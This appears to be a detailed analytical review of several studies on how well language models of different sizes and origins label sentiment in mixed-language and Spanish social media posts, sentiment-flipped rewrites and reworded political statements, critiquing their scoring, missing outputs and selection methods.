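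Gemma-3-27B returned no label for about 810 of the 1,547 rewrites, so how well it follows a change in sentiment depends on what it would have answered for those. Treating F1 as the share of returned labels that were right gives a rough range. Gemma-3-27B would have followed 47 per cent of the flips if all the missing answers were wrong, and 99 per cent, slightly more than GPT-4, if they were all right. The range is the same for Mistral-7B, 44 to 97 per cent for OpenChat-3.5, and 35 to 97 per cent for LLaMA-3-8B.

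Neither extreme is likely. If Gemma-3-27B had got four in five of the missing rewrites right, its total would be about 89 per cent, below GPT-4's but well above half. The published figures aren't enough to narrow the range, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap between these four models and GPT-4 is large, small or zero.

It's also unclear why the labels are missing. Ochieng and colleagues suggest that the flipped messages disrupted the models' processing, but they don't say what the models returned instead of a label. Small models sometimes produce faulty JSON, which a program can't read, but Gemma-3-27B had returned valid labels for all 1,547 original messages. Some models may have refused to judge hostile messages about people's health, or given answers so long that they were cut off.

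The most suspicious detail is how similar the coverage figures are. Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-7B both labelled 47.6 per cent of the rewrites, about 736 messages, and OpenChat-3.5 labelled 47.4 per cent. The first two models come from different companies, and Gemma is almost four times the size of Mistral, so it would be odd for their totals to match this closely if each had failed on the messages that were hard for it to classify. A shared technical cause, such as a run that ended early, would explain the match better, though this is a guess. Comparing the lists of missing messages would help to settle it. If all three models missed the same block of the file, the fault probably lay in the set-up, while different gaps for each would make the models themselves the likelier cause.

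A facilitator who wanted to spot distressed members would still have little use for a program that skipped half the messages, whatever the reason, and effective F1 captures that failure well enough. But a program that returns no label hasn't changed its reading of the message, and resending it might be enough to get a label.

The same problem affects effective confidence, which is a model's average confidence multiplied by its coverage. Gemma-3-27B's average confidence in its labels for the rewrites was 4.70 out of 5, but multiplying by coverage lowers this to 2.24, which makes the model look unsure. Almost all the labels it returned were correct, so its high confidence in them was reasonable, although Ochieng and colleagues call it overconfident for reporting such high confidence while skipping more than half of the messages. Phi-4 is a better example of overconfidence, because it had the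 highest average confidence of all seven models, 4.71, and the lowest F1 on the rewrites.

### Whether GPT-4 had an advantage

GPT-4 wrote the rewrites and picked the best ones, and two versions of GPT-4 then took the test. The selection is the bigger worry because GPT-4 had to choose the rewrite that flipped the sentiment most effectively, so it probably discarded many that were unclear to it. Gardner and colleagues had warned against checking a model's answers while writing test items, and using GPT-4 to select the rewrites probably tailored the test to its strengths.

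People found the flip clear in 79 per cent of the sampled rewrites, but both GPT-4 models gave the intended label about 98 per cent of the time. Some of that difference may arise because GPT-4 can detect the intended sentiment in text GPT-4 wrote, even where people don't. Another reason may be that choosing between three labels is easier than judging whether a flip is clear.

There are two reasons to think the advantage was small. The GPT-4 models were already slightly ahead on the human-written originals (0.96 and 0.97, against 0.94 for the best open-weight models). And if the rewrites contained signals that only GPT-4 could pick up, other models should have done worse on them, yet Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-7B reached 0.98 on the half they labelled. This second point would be much stronger if they had labelled the other half too.

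A fairer test would show every model the same set of rewrites, written by people or by several models. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues later used model-specific rewrites, which removes GPT-4's advantage but makes the models' scores harder to compare.

### What the explanations add

The GPT-4 models have a clearer lead in the explanations they gave for their labels. Two people rated 480 explanations yes or no on four criteria: faithfulness to the message, fit with the cultural and linguistic context, logic, and clarity and completeness. GPT-4 also rated explanations. It gave higher ratings than the people did, particularly to the open-weight models, but ranked the models in much the same order, so it is unlikely that the GPT-4 models led only because GPT-4 rates its own writing more highly.

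The table shows the share of explanations that passed on two of the questions, first for messages the annotators agreed on and then for the rewrites.

| Model | Faithful, agreed messages | Faithful, rewrites | Clear, agreed messages | Clear, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4-32k | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
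| Phi-4 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Faithfulness and completeness dropped sharply after the flip for OpenChat-3.5 and Phi-4, and Phi-4's drop matches its lower F1. Ochieng and colleagues report a sharp drop especially for Mistral-7B, OpenChat-3.5 and LLaMA-3-8B, but Mistral-7B improved slightly on both measures and LLaMA-3-8B hardly changed. Each model had only about 30 rated explanations in each group, so a change of a few hundredths is not meaningful.

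The explanations better show how well the models understood the messages. Mistral-7B tied for the best F1 on the agreed messages but gave the worst explanations. Ochieng and colleagues had found the same mismatch in 2024, when Mistral-7B had the highest F1 of seven models, with GPT-4 close behind. In that study, 94 per cent of the messages were neutral and the score gave more weight to common labels, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored about 0.91. Mistral-7B was best at recognising neutral messages, while the GPT-4 models were better at spotting the rare negative ones. Llama-2-70b came last despite having ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, so size alone didn't help much there either.

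The 2024 study also prints the models' full explanations for several messages. Both GPT-4 models correctly translated "Me siyo beste yako" ("I'm not your friend") and labelled it negative. Mistral-7B took it to mean "I am not your best" and labelled it neutral. Gemma-7b, an older and smaller relative of Gemma-3-27B, read it as "I am your best friend" and labelled it positive.

But a better translation doesn't always lead to a better label. Both GPT-4 models correctly translated "Kama hauko shule shindaapo", the put-down about staying away if you're not in school, but classified it as neutral advice. Llama-2-70b misread it as saying the school was closed, inferred that the writer was sad, and so correctly labelled it "negative".

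A model that gets the right label from a wrong translation could easily change its label when a word changes but the meaning doesn't. This is some reason to expect the GPT-4 models to be steadier on mixed-language messages, and a better one than the drop in effective F1. The evidence is still indirect, and Ochieng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model's explanation reflects how it chose the label. In 2024 they also described the GPT-4 models as highly consistent across similar messages, but they based this on a close reading of explanations for 261 messages. The first author analysed all of these, and three other native speakers reviewed 15. This didn't produce a measure of consistency that can be compared with other studies.

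### The 76 disputed messages

The evidence that open models perform poorly on ambiguous text is much weaker than the evidence about sentiment flips. It comes from the 76 messages on which the two annotators disagreed. Ochieng and colleagues don't report how any model labelled these messages, so readers can't tell whether the models matched one annotator, labelled every message neutral or differed from one another.

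Ochieng and colleagues report ratings of 120 explanations. The two GPT-4 models, Gemma-3-27B and LLaMA-3-8B gave usable explanations for the disputed messages. The other three models produced no output under the same prompt, which Ochieng and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the messages. But a message isn't hard to process just because two fluent speakers disagree about its tone, and these three models had labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the agreed messages. As with the rewrites, Ochieng and colleagues treat missing output as evidence of how the models read the text.

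The detailed results lack ratings for one of the four models, LLaMA-3-8B. GPT-4-Turbo got full marks on all four questions. Gemma-3-27B, the only open-weight model with published ratings for ambiguous messages, did about as well as the GPT-4 models. It got full marks on three questions and 0.975 for clarity, slightly ahead of GPT-4-32k, which got 0.95 for both clarity and cultural fit.

High ratings also don't show that a model would read a message the same way again. A model could label the disputed message about eating too much "negative" on one run and "neutral" on the next, with equally good explanations, and raters could give both full marks.

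Ochieng and colleagues don't report repeating or rewording any questions. The closest result they report is a comparison of different models' labels on the agreed messages. The two GPT-4 models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. If their labels were distributed like the annotators', they disagreed on about 12 per cent of messages that both annotators had found clear. Gemma-3-27B and Phi-4, two open-weight models from different companies, agreed slightly more often, with a kappa of 0.73. GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral-7B had a kappa of only 0.48. These figures don't measure the stability of either GPT-4 model, because two models can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. They do show that choosing a different version of GPT-4 could change the label even on messages that people found easy.

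## The Mexican election-posts experiment

Fifteen months after the Nairobi paper, Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues adapted its design to posts about Mexico's 2024 elections. They found that GPT-4.1-mini did far better than two small open-weight models at labelling sentiment-flipped rewrites, but the three models scored almost the same on posts that had divided the human annotators. Each model was tested on its own rewrites, so a low score could reflect poor rewriting, poor labelling or both.

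### The posts and their annotators

The posts appeared on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube between January and July 2024. They come from a collection of 2,000 posts that several of the same researchers introduced in *Pre-Trained and Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis of Spanish Social Media* (2026). The newer paper uses 1,354 posts without explaining the difference. Three native Spanish speakers labelled each post independently. All three agreed on 849 posts, and at least one disagreed on the other 505.

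| Platform | Posts | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 338 | 144 | 99 | 95 | 31% |
| Instagram | 342 | 193 | 52 | 97 | 36% |
| X | 379 | 72 | 276 | 31 | 33% |
| YouTube | 295 | 14 | 67 | 214 | 52% |
| All | 1,354 | 423 | 494 | 437 | 37% |

YouTube has by far the most neutral posts and the most disagreement. This fits the Nairobi examples, where annotators mostly disagreed about whether a message expressed any feeling. Neutral posts are hard for models too. *Beyond Words*, an article about the earlier study by Valverde-Rebaza, Martín del Campo Huerta and Cañete Sifuentes, calls neutral the most challenging of the three labels.

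The earlier study compared newer language models with older ones such as BERT and its Spanish counterpart BETO, and the newer models performed better. It reported results by platform and didn't separate the posts that people agreed on from those they disputed. The new study separates them and adds sentiment-flipped text.

### How each model wrote and chose its rewrites

Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, Llama3.1:8b and DeepSeek-r1:8b, which its developer trained to reason before answering. Each model had to return a label, supporting keywords, a short explanation and a confidence score. The analysis uses only the labels, so it doesn't show whether a model was right for a good reason.

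The researchers asked each model to write three versions of each of the 917 positive or negative posts, reversing the sentiment but keeping the topic, political context and informal tone. They raised the temperature to 0.9 for this step to get more varied rewrites. They then chose one of the three versions in two different ways and tested the model on both choices.

One way was to take the version with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each successive piece of the text a probability p_i, based on what came before it, and for N pieces

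perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

If every piece had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. Choosing the rewrite with the lowest perplexity favours ordinary wording, but it doesn't check that the sentiment has changed. It could therefore select a fluent rewrite that still praises the candidate over a clumsy one that attacks him.

The other way was to have the model itself pick the version that best reversed the sentiment while staying fluent, realistic and true to the context. The model also had to label the sentiment of the version it picked, so it labelled each chosen rewrite twice, once when choosing it and once in the test. Comparing the two labels would have given a simple measure of consistency, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

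### What the models scored

These are the F1 scores when the models got instructions but no worked examples, which researchers call zero-shot prompting.

| Posts | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-r1:8b | Llama3.1:8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Disputed | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Flips of agreed posts, chosen by perplexity | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Flips of agreed posts, chosen by the model | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
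| Flips of disputed posts, chosen by perplexity | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Flips of disputed posts, chosen by the model | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

All three models' scores fell by about half on disputed posts. GPT-4.1-mini's lead shrank from 0.12 to 0.05, and with 505 posts, chance could explain much of a lead that small. Its lead was large only on sentiment-flipped posts, reaching 0.33 to 0.38 on rewrites of agreed posts.

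Worked examples made little difference. When Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues added up to three labelled posts per category, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 0.88 to 0.89 on agreed posts and from 0.44 to 0.47 on disputed ones. DeepSeek gained 0.01 and 0.02 respectively, while Llama lost 0.04 and 0.01. No score on the sentiment-flipped posts changed by more than 0.04. The newer paper gives the earlier study's averages as 0.768 without examples and 0.782 with them, although that study, *Beyond Words*, had called the gains substantial.

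Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues take the small effect as a sign that the posts are hard to interpret, since examples of correct labelling should have helped if the instructions had been unclear. That is reasonable for the original posts, but examples would also fail to help with the flipped posts if the rewrites hadn't changed their sentiment.

### What counts as correct on a disputed post

The annotators would do badly on disputed posts, averaging at most 67 per cent, if the researchers marked them as they marked the models, against one consolidated label per post. When two annotators outvote the third and the consolidated label is the majority's, two of the three match it, so the average is 67 per cent. When all three disagree, only one can match the label, so the average is 33 per cent. On agreed posts, the annotators score 100 per cent by definition.

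So the accuracy of the people who supplied the labels would drop by at least 33 points between agreed and disputed posts. The models' F1 scores dropped by 0.37 to 0.44. The comparison is rough because accuracy and F1 are different measures, but it suggests that much of the models' drop comes from scoring against one answer on posts where people gave several.

Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues conclude that models become less reliable where people disagree. A better test would compare each model's label with all three annotators' labels. If two annotators chose "negative" and one chose "neutral", a model that answers "neutral" agrees with one native speaker, whereas "positive" looks more like a mistake. The researchers say they have released the three-way annotations, so anyone with the models' answers could make this comparison.

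The disputed posts also complicate the flip test. A rewrite's intended label is the opposite of the original's consolidated label, but the model may have classified the original differently. If it classified a positive-labelled post as negative, it might rewrite the post as praise, correctly classify the rewrite as positive and still be marked wrong. Including the original label in the prompt would reduce this risk, but the paper only summarises its prompts and doesn't specify whether they included it.

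GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on sentiment-flipped rewrites of disputed posts (0.55) than on the disputed posts themselves (0.44). The researchers suggest that its rewrites sometimes expressed a sentiment more explicitly than the originals. Another likely reason is that the study compares the rewrites, which include no neutral posts, with all the original posts, which do. The Nairobi study avoided this mismatch by comparing its rewrites with only the positive and negative messages they came from.

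### A possible ceiling of two-thirds

The missing neutral posts may also have capped the scores on the flips. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues give one F1 score for each condition but don't state how they averaged it over the three labels. If they took a simple average, then

F1 = (F1 for negative + F1 for neutral + F1 for positive) / 3

No rewrite was supposed to be neutral, so a model can never be right when it answers "neutral". That makes TP, the number of correct answers in the F1 formula, zero for this label, so one "neutral" answer is enough to make the F1 for neutral exactly zero. If the model never answers "neutral", the formula divides zero by zero, and scoring programs often count that as zero too. Even with perfect scores for the other two labels, the average would be

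(1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67

GPT-4.1-mini's 0.65 would then be close to the highest possible score. The average of its positive and negative scores would be 0.65 × 3/2, or about 0.98, the same as the GPT-4 models scored in Nairobi. Ochieng and colleagues averaged only the positive and negative scores for their rewrites, so their highest possible score was 1.

Other averages don't have this ceiling. A weighted average, for example, counts each label in proportion to how many posts should have it, so neutral would have no weight and a perfect model would score 1. The researchers use weighted scores from their earlier study as a reference line in their charts, so they may have weighted the new scores too.

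The scores fit the simple average better. GPT-4.1-mini scored between 0.64 and 0.66 on flips of agreed posts, just under the ceiling, with and without examples and with both ways of choosing rewrites. No model scored above 0.67 on any set of flips. It would also be odd for GPT-4.1-mini to get about a third of these rewrites wrong after writing them itself and, in half the tests, picking the clearest one. This evidence is circumstantial, and a real score of 0.65 out of 1 is still possible. The scoring code or the individual answers would settle the question, and the researchers say their materials are in a public GitHub repository.

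If the ceiling is real, it removes most of the evidence that GPT-4.1-mini has trouble with flips. Its reported score fell by 0.23 or 0.24 from agreed posts to their rewrites, but a model that scored 0.88 on the agreed posts and then labelled every rewrite correctly would appear to fall by 0.21. That model would also score below the paper's reference line of 0.768, so falling short of the line wouldn't indicate a weakness.

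The ceiling can't explain the low scores of the other two models. The next table gives each model's score on flips of agreed posts, chosen by perplexity, as a percentage of the highest possible score. The last row gives the score of a program that ignores the text and picks "positive" or "negative" at random with equal probability.

| | If the average covers three labels | If neutral doesn't count |
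|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-r1:8b | 41% | 27% |
| Llama3.1:8b | 45% | 30% |
| Coin toss | about 50% | about 50% |

GPT-4.1-mini is well ahead whether or not the ceiling applies, and its lead is larger if it does. DeepSeek and Llama do worse than a coin toss in both columns.

### Bad writing or bad reading

DeepSeek and Llama did worse than chance, which is surprising because both scored 0.76 on the original posts that people agreed on. A model that reads clear posts fairly well should beat chance on rewrites that clearly express the opposite sentiment, so perhaps many of the rewrites didn't clearly express it. If Llama tried to turn praise into criticism but left the praise in place, it would be marked wrong for correctly labelling the result "positive". It would also be marked wrong for labelling a lukewarm rewrite "neutral".

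The final score can't separate these problems. Suppose, for example, that a model follows 45 per cent of flips and never gives the intended label when a rewrite has failed.

| Rewrites with the intended sentiment | Of those, labelled correctly | Flips followed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 45% |
| 56% | 80% | 45% |
| 45% | 100% | 45% |

The model in the first row writes perfectly but reads badly, and the opposite is true of the model in the last row. A company monitoring public opinion would want the last model, because the job only requires reading other people's posts.

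Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues describe two checks on the rewrites in their methods but don't give figures for either in their results. The checks were the flip rate, which is the share of chosen rewrites whose sentiment had changed, and the number of words or word pieces the model had inserted, deleted or replaced. No people rated the rewrites, and the researchers say they make no claims about the rewrites' quality. They also don't report how often each model returned a valid label, so missing answers, which caused most of the losses in Nairobi, may have lowered these scores as well.

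They acknowledge that a model may prefer rewrites that are easy for it to classify, and argue that the similar results from the two selection methods partly address this. But both methods choose from the same three rewrites by the same model, so neither could find one that reversed the sentiment if none of the three did.

A study with a similar design suggests that small models do have trouble writing text that reverses a label. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models label English film reviews, make small edits to reverse their own labels, and then label the edited reviews. In a second task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The models were from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and had from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Across both tasks, models'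 labels changed 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in size.

That flip rate also depends on both how well a model writes and how well it reads, but Kalyvas and colleagues have a second measure based only on the edits. People had already marked the words in each text that justified its label. Larger models made a greater share of their edits to those words (a correlation of 0.78 with model size). Size was much more weakly correlated with how close the edited text stayed to the original (0.32). So the smaller models differed from the larger ones more in which words they edited than in how much of the text they changed.

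This makes it likely that bad writing contributed to the Mexican result, but doesn't show how much. Film reviews are longer and usually more explicit than political posts, and these models had only two labels in each task. The instructions also mattered. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models identify the key evidence before editing, the edits matched the human markings better but changed the models' labels less often.

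The Mexican researchers could separate writing skill from reading skill by having every model label every other model's rewrites. If all three models did badly on Llama's rewrites, the problem would be Llama's writing. If GPT-4.1-mini labelled them correctly and Llama didn't, the problem would be Llama's reading. The researchers would also need people to check a sample, because all three models can misread a text in the same way.

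### The two flip studies together

The OpenAI models handled sentiment-flipped text best in both studies. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect in the Nairobi study, and GPT-4.1-mini may have been nearly perfect in the Mexican one. However, a GPT model wrote the flipped text in both studies, so neither result shows how well these models would handle flips written by people.

The small open-weight models did worse in both studies, but for different reasons. In Nairobi, most of them returned no label for more than half of the rewrites but were nearly always right when they answered. In Mexico, they scored below chance on rewrites they had written themselves. LLaMA-3-8B had an F1 of 0.93 on the GPT-4 rewrites it labelled, while Llama3.1:8b, a later model of the same size, scored 0.30 on its own rewrites, or 0.45 without the possible ceiling. The studies used different languages, and LLaMA-3-8B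 may have answered only the easier messages. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model seems able to recognise a reversed sentiment when a stronger model has written the text.

Someone who needs one program to both write and label rewrites has good reason to avoid these small models. The evidence that they misread text whose sentiment has been properly flipped is much weaker. Only Phi-4 provides fairly direct evidence of this, because it answered nearly every time in Nairobi and still lost accuracy.

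Neither study shows that open-weight models handle ambiguity worse. Ochieng and colleagues published no labels for their disputed messages, and in the Mexican study all three models lost about half their score. Both studies test whether models follow a change in meaning, but neither reports asking a model the same question twice, so they don't test whether a model gives the same reading when the text stays the same.

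Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues warn against drawing a general comparison between proprietary and open-weight models, partly because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1-mini. They add that the differences could come from instruction tuning, training data, alignment methods or how much text in other languages the models learned from. They also say the results don't represent frontier models or larger open-weight ones.

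No study appears to have used this design, with both disputed texts and flips, on the frontier or large open-weight models of 2026. Related work such as *iFlip* (2026) compares methods of writing flips using larger open models, including Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.3, but its texts are film reviews, news articles and sentence pairs rather than posts that divided annotators. The study by Kalyvas and colleagues better indicates what larger models might do. All ten of its models are open-weight, and the large ones were much better than the small ones at reversing a text and recognising the result.

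## Small and large models of the same family

Kalyvas and colleagues compared large and small models from the same two families, so they could link their results to size. A family is a set of models that one developer builds to a similar design in several sizes. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with political opinions and factual beliefs. In the political study, the larger models changed sides less often when researchers reworded a statement, but they also gave more answers close to neutral. In the research on factual beliefs, size had no consistent effect.

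### What a family comparison holds fixed

GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-8B differ in developer, age and training as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B share a developer and a generation, so if the larger one gives more stable readings, neither developer nor age can explain the difference.

Models in the same family can still differ in more than size. A developer may train the larger model on more text or fine-tune the two differently. It may also train the smaller model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, which could pass on some of the larger model's stability and hide part of the effect of size. A comparison within a family therefore shows what users gain by choosing the larger model, which is not exactly the effect of the extra parameters alone.

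Comparing models of the same family also can't show how open weights affect stability. Every model in the political and factual studies has open weights, so the studies offer no comparison with a proprietary model of the same size. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, has about one-fourteenth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, and a trend among small models may not hold for a model that large.

### Political statements in different wordings

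*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compares Gemma-3-4B with Gemma-3-12B, and Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-14B. It uses 239 policy statements from voting-advice applications, which match voters with parties. The table shows the paper's six kinds of rewrite, using a shortened version of a statement about whether event organisers should be able to ask for vaccination certificates.

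| Rewrite | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Organisers should not be able to request a certificate | reversed |
| Opposite | Organisers should be unable to request a certificate | reversed |
| Passive | A certificate should be able to be requested by organisers | kept |
| It-cleft | It is a certificate that organisers should be able to request | kept |
| Wh-cleft | What organisers should be able to request is a certificate | kept |
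| Support verb | Organisers should be able to make a request for a certificate | kept |

The negations and opposites came from an existing dataset. Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the other four kinds of rewrite, and the researchers checked those four by hand. Some statements didn't suit every kind, so only 122 have a support-verb version.

Each model played a voter and rated every statement 30 times, at a temperature of 0.8, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Huang and colleagues counted a stance as clear only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average rating lay entirely above 4.3 or entirely below 3.7.

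They then looked at pairs in which the model took a clear stance on both the original and the rewrite. The model failed if it changed sides when the rewrite kept the meaning, or stayed on the same side when the rewrite reversed it. They also tested combinations of two rewrites.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with a clear stance | nearly all | just over half | 54–68% | 40–56% |
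| Failures, single rewrites | 3.5–27.0% | 0–19.0% | 0–23.0% | 0–14.3% |
| Failures, two rewrites that keep the meaning | 12.6–16.1% | 0–1.9% | 6.8–16.7% | 0–3.1% |
| Failures, one that reverses it and one that keeps it | 28.3–37.3% | 10.0–33.0% | 21.7–48.3% | 8.3–28.6% |
| Failures, negation plus opposite | 32.6% | 8.8% | 25.4% | 6.5% |

In both families, the larger model failed less often on all 14 combinations. One of the biggest gaps, shown in the last row, was on statements reversed twice, such as "Organisers should not be unable to request a certificate". The two reversals cancel out, so the meaning is the same as the original, but the 4-billion-parameter models still changed sides on a quarter to a third of these statements. For single rewrites, failure rates were highest when the meaning was reversed, so these models were worse at changing their stance when the meaning changed than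 at keeping it when the meaning stayed the same.

But the larger models' advantage may come partly from the pairs that the researchers left out. Suppose two models would each change sides on 20 of 100 rewrites, and 15 of those changes involve the 45 statements on which their leanings are weakest. If the first model gives a clear answer on all 100, its failure rate is 20 per cent. If the second answers close to neutral on those 45, they are excluded, and it fails on 5 of the remaining 55, or 9 per cent. The second model's failure rate is less than half the first's, even though rewording affects both equally.

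Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models take fewer clear stances because they are less overconfident. The models' developers may also have trained them to avoid taking sides on politics. The failure rate can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, and it leaves out any rewrite that moves a model from clear agreement to neutral. That omission is a serious gap for studying sentiment, where people's disagreements are often about whether a message is neutral.

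### How far the ratings moved

A second measure includes every pair, whether or not the stance was clear. For each statement, Huang and colleagues took the average of the 30 ratings of the original and the average of the 30 ratings of the rewrite. The typical shift is

shift = √(mean of (original average − rewrite average)²)

The next table shows this shift, in points on the seven-point scale, for the rewrites that keep the meaning. The percentages, calculated from the published variances, compare the shift with the typical difference between the model's ratings of two unrelated statements.

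| Rewrite | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1.11 (52%) | 0.62 (37%) | 0.68 (49%) | 0.40 (39%) |
| It-cleft | 1.23 (58%) | 0.92 (57%) | 0.89 (69%) | 0.60 (61%) |
| Wh-cleft | 1.20 (57%) | 0.82 (50%) | 0.84 (65%) | 0.57 (57%) |
| Support verb | 0.63 (27%) | 0.53 (30%) | 0.58 (41%) | 0.28 (27%) |

Most of these shifts are too large to be due to chance. When the same model rated the same statement twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.24 to 0.57 points. Averaging 30 ratings reduces this noise to about a fifth of its size, so even the smallest shift in the table is well above the remaining noise.

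Size seems to help, but less than the failure rates suggest. The shifts in points are smaller for the larger model in every row. However, the larger models' ratings were also closer together in general, which can make shifts smaller by itself: a model that always answered 4 would have no shift at all. The percentages adjust for this, and they show a much smaller advantage. Qwen3-14B is still steadier than Qwen3-4B on all four rewrites. Gemma-3-12B is clearly steadier than Gemma-3-4B on passives, somewhat steadier on wh-clefts, and about as steady on the other two.

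Shifts in points are hard to interpret for negations and opposites because the published formula counts any movement as a shift, so a model that correctly moved from 6 to 2 would have a shift of 4 points. Huang and colleagues describe Gemma-3-12B's smaller shifts on these rewrites (about 1.6 points, against 1.7 and 2.1 for Gemma-3-4B) as an improvement, but a smaller shift could also mean that the model reversed its rating less fully. The failure rates are better evidence because they take direction into account.

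Some of the shifts on the other rewrites may be reasonable too. For example, "It is a certificate that organisers should be able to request" can suggest that they shouldn't be able to request anything else. The two kinds of cleft, which add this emphasis, produced the largest shifts in all four models. The support-verb rewrites, which add almost no emphasis, produced the smallest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in meaning may remain despite their checks. They also note that they tested only four fairly small models on one English dataset.

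Two earlier studies they cite, on voting-advice statements and on questions from the World Values Survey, also found that larger models were generally steadier but still sensitive to wording. All these studies test the model's own opinions, whereas a sentiment label is a judgement about what somebody else wrote. A model could understand both versions of a statement perfectly and still give different opinions. The two tasks are still similar because their answers have a positive side, a negative side and a neutral middle.

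### Tracing the shift inside the model

Huang and colleagues also looked for the place inside a model where a rewrite changes its answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result further. The numbers these parts produce are called activations. The researchers used a form of causal tracing called activation patching, which works as follows:

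1. Run the model on the original statement and save its activations at the last position in the prompt, just before it gives a rating.
2. Run it on the rewrite and record how likely it is to give each of the seven ratings.
3. Run it on the rewrite again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the original.
4. Measure how much closer this brings the ratings to those for the original.
5. Repeat this for every layer, replacing the attention output, the feed-forward output or the output of the whole layer.

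To compare two sets of ratings, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move along the scale, and how far. If d₀ is the distance between the original and the rewrite before patching, and d₁ is the distance that remains afterwards, then

restoration = 1 − d₁ / d₀

Suppose a model always rates the original 6 and the rewrite 4, so the distance is 2. If a patch raises the rewrite's rating to 5, the remaining distance is 1 and the restoration score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the original ratings, and a negative score means it moved the rewrite's ratings further from them.

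Replacing a whole layer's output worked best, especially in the middle and later layers. Replacing only the attention or feed-forward output had a much weaker effect, and in the larger models it mostly pushed the ratings towards neutral. The pattern was similar whether a rewrite kept or reversed the meaning. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes both kinds of rewrite in much the same way to reach its final rating.

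This result is less informative than it may seem, because a layer's output carries forward everything the model has computed so far at that position. The rating depends only on the last layer's output, so replacing that output automatically restores the original rating. The researchers say they expected whole-layer patches to do best for this reason. They also say that their method finds places where a patch is enough to restore the answer, which may not be where the sensitivity to wording starts.

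The tracing also can't explain why the larger models were steadier. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B changed sides too rarely on the meaning-preserving rewrites for the researchers to trace those changes. In these two models, they traced only negation and opposite pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its stance. The tracing therefore shows where a correct reversal takes effect in the larger models, but doesn't cover their failures.

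### Factual beliefs and model size

Models can also be unsteady about facts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how well a model's support for one statement holds up when another statement comes before it. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but its support for the Oslo statement is more fragile if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible.

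They didn't ask the models for answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" examples were about invented places, drugs and words. If the probe sorted a statement as true, they called it one of the model's beliefs. They then put another statement x in front of each belief P, in the form "Given x, P", and used a second probe to estimate how strongly the model still supported P. The stability of a belief is

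γ(P) = statements x that leave support for P above the threshold / all statements x tried

The threshold is the lowest support that any of the model's beliefs had on its own. The statements x include everything the probe didn't sort as false. For city locations, each model had around 630 beliefs and 1,200 such statements, which gave more than 700,000 pairs. Most of the added statements are unrelated to the belief, so this largely tests whether irrelevant information weakens it.

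The researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 73 billion parameters, three each from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The median model had an average stability of 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for drugs and the conditions they treat. Stability clearly varied by subject, but it had no consistent relationship with the number of parameters or layers. Some of the smallest models were less stable on cities and drugs, but size made little difference on word definitions, which the researchers describe as comparatively ambiguous.

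With 12 models, this null result can't rule out a modest effect, and in most of the families the models differ in age as well as size. The smallest Gemma model belongs to an older generation than the other two, the smallest Llama model belongs to a newer one, and the three Mistral models came out over ten months. Only the three Qwen2.5 models came out together. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had markedly lower stability for drugs than the larger two, so size may help where small models lack knowledge. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's results are consistent with this, since the open-weight models they tested became more stable when given relevant medical material.

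Instruction tuning had a more consistent effect than size. Dies and colleagues compared each tuned model with the untuned version of the same size, using only statements that both treated as true. The tuned version was more stable in 28 of 36 comparisons, although the size of the difference varied a lot. This somewhat supports Ochieng and colleagues' suggestion that instruction tuning helped make GPT-4 stable. It also shows why comparing two sizes can mislead if the developer tuned them differently.

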